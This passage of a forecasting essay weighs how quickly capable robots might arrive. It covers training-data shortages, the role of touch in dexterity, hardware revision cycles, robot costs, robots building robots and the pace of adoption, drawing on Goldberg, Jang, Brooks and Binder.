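The calculation assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, and that only video paired with a robot's movements counts. Goldberg defends the second assumption by explaining the limits of other sources. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but exact finger movements are very hard to recover from a flat picture. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but it is unreliable for handling objects, because grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically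 rough surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Goldberg's remedy is to put robots to work at narrow jobs and save the data they record. Ambi's machines combine learned models with conventional engineering, and people help when a machine drops a package. In four years the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. That is far more data than in the largest dataset he describes, but sorting packages probably teaches a robot little about tying shoelaces. Goldberg hopes companies can expand from each job to similar ones, as Ambi did from sorting packages to stacking them.

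His view is not the consensus. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to collect more data or rely on conventional engineering. It also reports that Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect humanoids to work as surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years.

### Learning from other kinds of data

The strongest reply to Goldberg is that a robot can learn most of what it needs from recordings that contain no robot. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, roboticist Eric Jang (2026) writes that he used to think a home robot would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He changed his mind after several companies trained models on other data and then added a small amount from the robot they wanted to control. The companies first used data from other robots, then from handheld grippers, and in 2026 from video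 filmed by people wearing cameras.

Jang gives only orders of magnitude for the data that robotics companies now use. The table converts his ranges into years of continuous recording.

| Kind of data | Hours in 2026 | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First-person video of people | 1–9 million | 114–1,027 |
| Handheld grippers | 100,000–900,000 | 11–103 |
| Teleoperated robots | 10,000–90,000 | 1–10 |

Robots have about 90 to 800 times less data than Goldberg's language model if all of this data counts equally, and 10,000 to 90,000 times less if only teleoperation counts. How serious the shortage is therefore depends mostly on how much robots can learn from watching people.

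Physical Intelligence has some evidence that broad training carries over to other tasks. Its robot model completed about half of its attempts at the Robot Olympics challenges and got 72% of the way through on average. A vision-language model given the same practice, but no broad robot training, never completed a task and averaged 9%. The company ran this test itself, and the results don't show how much more is needed before a robot is reliable.

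How fast robots catch up depends on how quickly their failure rate falls as training data grows. Suppose a robot fails 48% of the time, and each tenfold increase in data halves its failure rate. Getting the rate down to 1% would then take nearly 400,000 times as much data. If each tenfold increase instead cut the rate to a fifth, it would take about 250 times as much, which a well-funded company could plausibly collect.

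Jang expects researchers to measure such trends by testing how accurately models predict recorded movements, which doesn't require a robot. But success rates may not rise steadily even if prediction error falls steadily, because a robot can predict nearly every movement correctly and still fail at a task, for example by dropping a glass.

Jang also reports that the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are starting to do robot tasks "quite competently" without special training. Both are newer than the models that did so badly in Anthropic's kitchen tests, but he gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is.

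He expects robots to improve as language models did, perhaps within 12 to 24 months, because so many companies are now trying different approaches that one failure can't hold the field back. Having more companies makes success more likely unless they all face the same obstacle, such as robot hands that can't feel. He predicted that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027 and would tidy up and fold laundry for a few thousand enthusiasts, without replacing anyone.

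### Touch and dexterity

Rodney Brooks, the iRobot co-founder who dismissed the Beijing half-marathon, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the signals into a suitable form. Speech software, for example, usually starts from sound already split into frequency bands. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. If dexterity depends on touch, a robot will never learn it from video alone.

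Brooks's most vivid evidence is an experiment from Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. He adds that a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and that researchers have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch.

The experiment shows that people rely on touch, but a robot might manage without it. The woman had learned to handle matches with feeling in her fingers and lost that feeling minutes before the test, whereas a robot can practise without touch from the start. She still lit the match. One reader of the essay mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that Stenger works as a law clerk, and that the way she handles objects would not be good enough for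 factory work or nursing. He also gave the example of finding something by feel in a bag pocket he can't see into.

Another reader compared touch to language. Sceptics used to argue that a machine could not master language without experiencing the things words refer to, but language models did surprisingly well without that experience. The comparison is a fair warning against overconfidence, although a robot's mistakes in handling objects can cause physical damage, unlike a language model's odd choice of word.

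Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots spread peanut butter, used a key and washed a greasy pan, tasks from a list that Brooks had cited to show how much robots still could not do. The robots were not reliable, and one demonstration does not show that a business would be profitable, so his forecast could still be right. But the demonstration weakens the claim that robots need a rich sense of touch for all such tasks. Brooks's argument for touch is strongest for work that the hand hides from view, such as connecting a cable behind a panel.

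Brooks's argument also covers less than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). He criticises humanoids trained on ordinary video, but he expects specialised robots with wheels, suction cups or three arms to do many jobs, and those robots would count towards HLMI. He also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

### Robots that fall on people

A falling humanoid can injure someone, and Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size one that is walking. Small humanoids seem safe, but doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, and Brooks concludes that it then needs eight times as much energy. A simple topple would release 16 times as much energy, because the extra weight also falls from twice the height.

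Real robots don't scale up in such exact proportion. Unitree's 70 kg H2 Plus weighs twice as much as its 35 kg G1, so the danger increases less than Brooks's example implies. Brooks also worries about the powerful motors that humanoids use to keep their balance, because a falling robot's legs can swing fast enough to hurt anyone they hit.

A commenter who appears to work on Agility Robotics' Digit replied that factories can keep robots in fenced areas, as they already do with industrial arms. The commenter called two years a conservative estimate for when Digit could safely leave its enclosure in a factory. Brooks was not persuaded. A humanoid could unload boxes inside a fenced area, but it could not help an old man out of bed that way, and a robot on a wide, wheeled base may be easier to make safe for that job.

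### Building, breaking and repairing

A company can copy a program to a thousand computers in minutes and test a thousand versions at once. To test a new robot hand, it has to make the parts, assemble them, wear them out and find out why they broke. If developing better robots takes many such rounds, robotics will progress more slowly than software, even with excellent AI.

Physical Intelligence found that training can't fix some failures. Its robot could not turn a dress shirt's sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside, and the company hoped to fix this in its "next hardware revision". The robot also could not peel an orange without a tool. Brooks notes that two-fingered grippers, which date from the mid-1960s, are still the most common robot hands because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry.

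Suppose a household robot needs eight hardware revisions before it works well enough to sell. If each cycle of design, building and testing takes nine months, the revisions will take six years. With three-month cycles, they will take two years. But shorter tests may miss more faults, and if that doubled the number of revisions, sixteen three-month cycles would take four years.

Durability tests limit how short a design cycle can be. A test rig that closes a robot hand every two seconds, day and night, can repeat a working year's 720,000 closures in 17 days. Ten years' worth takes more than five months, longer than a three-month cycle. Engineers can start the next design before the test ends, but they risk repeating a flaw they haven't found yet. They can also test several designs at once, which costs more but may reduce the number of revisions.

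Developers used to have to collect much of the training data again for each new robot body. Jang's account suggests that this is changing, because the broad training hardly depends on the hardware and a polished demonstration may need only a few hours of data from the new robot. Honor moved quickly from making phones to making running robots, which also suggests that hardware cycles can be short.

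### AI that does robotics research

If AI can do research, it could also help design motors, write controllers and plan experiments. Binder (2026) says in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure is Anthropic's measure of its own work, but if it is even roughly right, robot software should become much cheaper to write.

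Robotics research includes machining, assembly and testing, so an AI that writes most of the code is not necessarily doing most of the research. Suppose a nine-month hardware cycle is split evenly between design and programming and building and testing. If AI does the design and programming ten times faster, the cycle takes 4.5 / 10 + 4.5, or just under five months. Even if design and programming were instant, the cycle would take four and a half months. Reaching three months would also require faster workshops and suppliers, or simulations good enough to replace some of the physical tests.

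AI could also reduce the number of revisions by choosing better designs, and that may be the larger gain. Going from eight five-month cycles to four would cut the total time from 40 months to 20.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that predictions of a rapid transformation often rest on AI capability alone and don't examine how hard the technology would be to build. Their examples include nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft. A better robot hand is far less speculative, but forecasters should still estimate how many prototypes it will take.

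### Mass production

Binder expects robots to become cheap because humanoids use much the same kinds of parts as cars. He thinks a humanoid should cost tens of thousands of dollars if it is built at the volumes of the car industry. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would save $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks.

Brooks expects robot prices to fall much less than those of digital technology. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he says that a machine that moves real loads can't keep shrinking as a computer chip does, and that robots might eventually fall to about a quarter of their current price. Stanford University gives average humanoid prices as high as $200,000 in 2024, so a cut of that size would bring them down to $50,000.

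The next table compares the payback time for a robot that works at human speed 24 hours a day with the payback time for one that works at a third of human speed 20 hours a day. It leaves out the cost of electricity, repairs and the wages of anyone who helps the robot.

| Price | Human speed, 24 hours a day | A third of human speed, 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 6 weeks | 21 weeks |
| $50,000 | 10 weeks | 36 weeks |
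| $200,000 | 40 weeks | 143 weeks |

Even Brooks's price would attract buyers if the robot replaced a worker, so the disagreement about cost matters less than the one about ability.

Mass production would also help with the shortage of data. A million robots recording eight hours a day would collect 100,000 years of data in less than four months. However, customers are unlikely to buy a million robots until the robots are useful, and they may not become useful without the data. Companies could start by selling robots for narrow jobs, such as parcel sorting, or to enthusiasts who will put up with a clumsy machine.

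### Robots that build robots

The most dramatic forecasts start from the fact that an economy can't manufacture workers. If robots did all the work, factories could make more robots, which could build more factories. Binder tries to estimate how fast this would happen. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot.

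His main evidence is a set of US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and machinery it takes to make aluminium. He treats robots as one more product and calculates how fast an economy that makes them could expand if it reinvested all its output. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for the time needed to build factories. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

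Growth would be slower at first because few robots and automated factories exist. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* also gives annual doubling as its headline result, but it is about Binder's own work and so isn't independent support.

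*The industrial explosion*, a research note from the same organisation, predicts that growth will speed up, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold increase takes about ten years at a constant growth rate, seven and a half years if the rate doubles after every five doublings, and two years if it doubles after each one.

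One reader objected that energy limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. If its panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them and the factory, the factory can't double in six months, however clever its robots are.

Binder anticipates the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it, because everyone else could move to that task. This works if the remaining task is easy to learn, but retraining people to repair high-voltage equipment, for example, could take years.

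The calculation is more convincing about what would follow from capable robots than about when they will arrive. Binder says that hardware is not the bottleneck, because industrial arms have long been strong and precise, and people have done skilled work through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. But he also says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not go. If a remote-controlled robot could work as well as a person on site, companies could hire workers in poorer countries to clean offices in richer ones. This is rare, which suggests that the robots are too clumsy or too expensive, or that the connection is too poor.

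An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), examined nine arguments against explosive growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks and doubts about the pace of automation. Binder's premises matter most on those two points.

### Where the two sides differ

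Brooks, Goldberg, Jang and Binder could all accept that today's robots are unreliable and that learning from data works, but they disagree about whether a better program would be enough. Binder thinks existing hardware is good enough, while Brooks thinks hands need senses nobody has built yet. Burden and colleagues' work on integration doesn't settle the question, because they blame both the robots' construction and their control. Physical Intelligence's results are mixed. Of the five hardest tasks the company considered, its robot completed three after extra training. The robot's gripper made the other two impossible, though a simple metal tool would have been enough for one of them.

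It is also unclear whether simulated practice carries over to contact with real objects. Stanford University agrees with Goldberg that simulations have to be calibrated with extensive real data. A good test would be to train a robot hand only in simulation and then give it a hundred real objects chosen by somebody else, including wet and soft ones. If it did as well as a hand trained on real objects, companies could replace years of physical practice with computing. If it failed, the case for a short delay would be weaker, but robots could still learn quickly from video.

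The length of a hardware cycle matters only if new hardware is necessary. If Binder is right about existing machines, even nine-month cycles would cause little delay. But if Brooks is right, the number of revisions matters at least as much as the length of each one, and nobody knows how many it will take to make a durable hand with a good sense of touch.

### From the first machine to general use

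Some of the longest estimates are about adoption. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread, and hardware needs even longer. Technologies that reshaped the economy did so only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. In 1987, Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway. In 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a small share of the city's cars.

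Binder replies that slow adoption can delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, and that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. That comparison favours generative AI because it is software that people can use on devices they already own. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* accepts that a breakthrough in robotics could come tomorrow but predicts slow deployment, citing the 40 years that electric power took to replace steam in factories.

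In the hardware example, faster growth in production saves more time than faster revisions. Suppose a company makes 1,000 robots after finishing its eight revisions, and the number in use then doubles every year. Reaching 100 million takes about 17 years from that point. Including the revisions, the total is about 23 years if each revision takes nine months, and 19 if each takes three. If the number of robots doubles only every two years, those totals rise to 39 and 35. Faster revisions therefore save four years at either growth rate, while faster growth saves about 16. The years spent filling homes and factories with robots don't count towards a date for HLMI.
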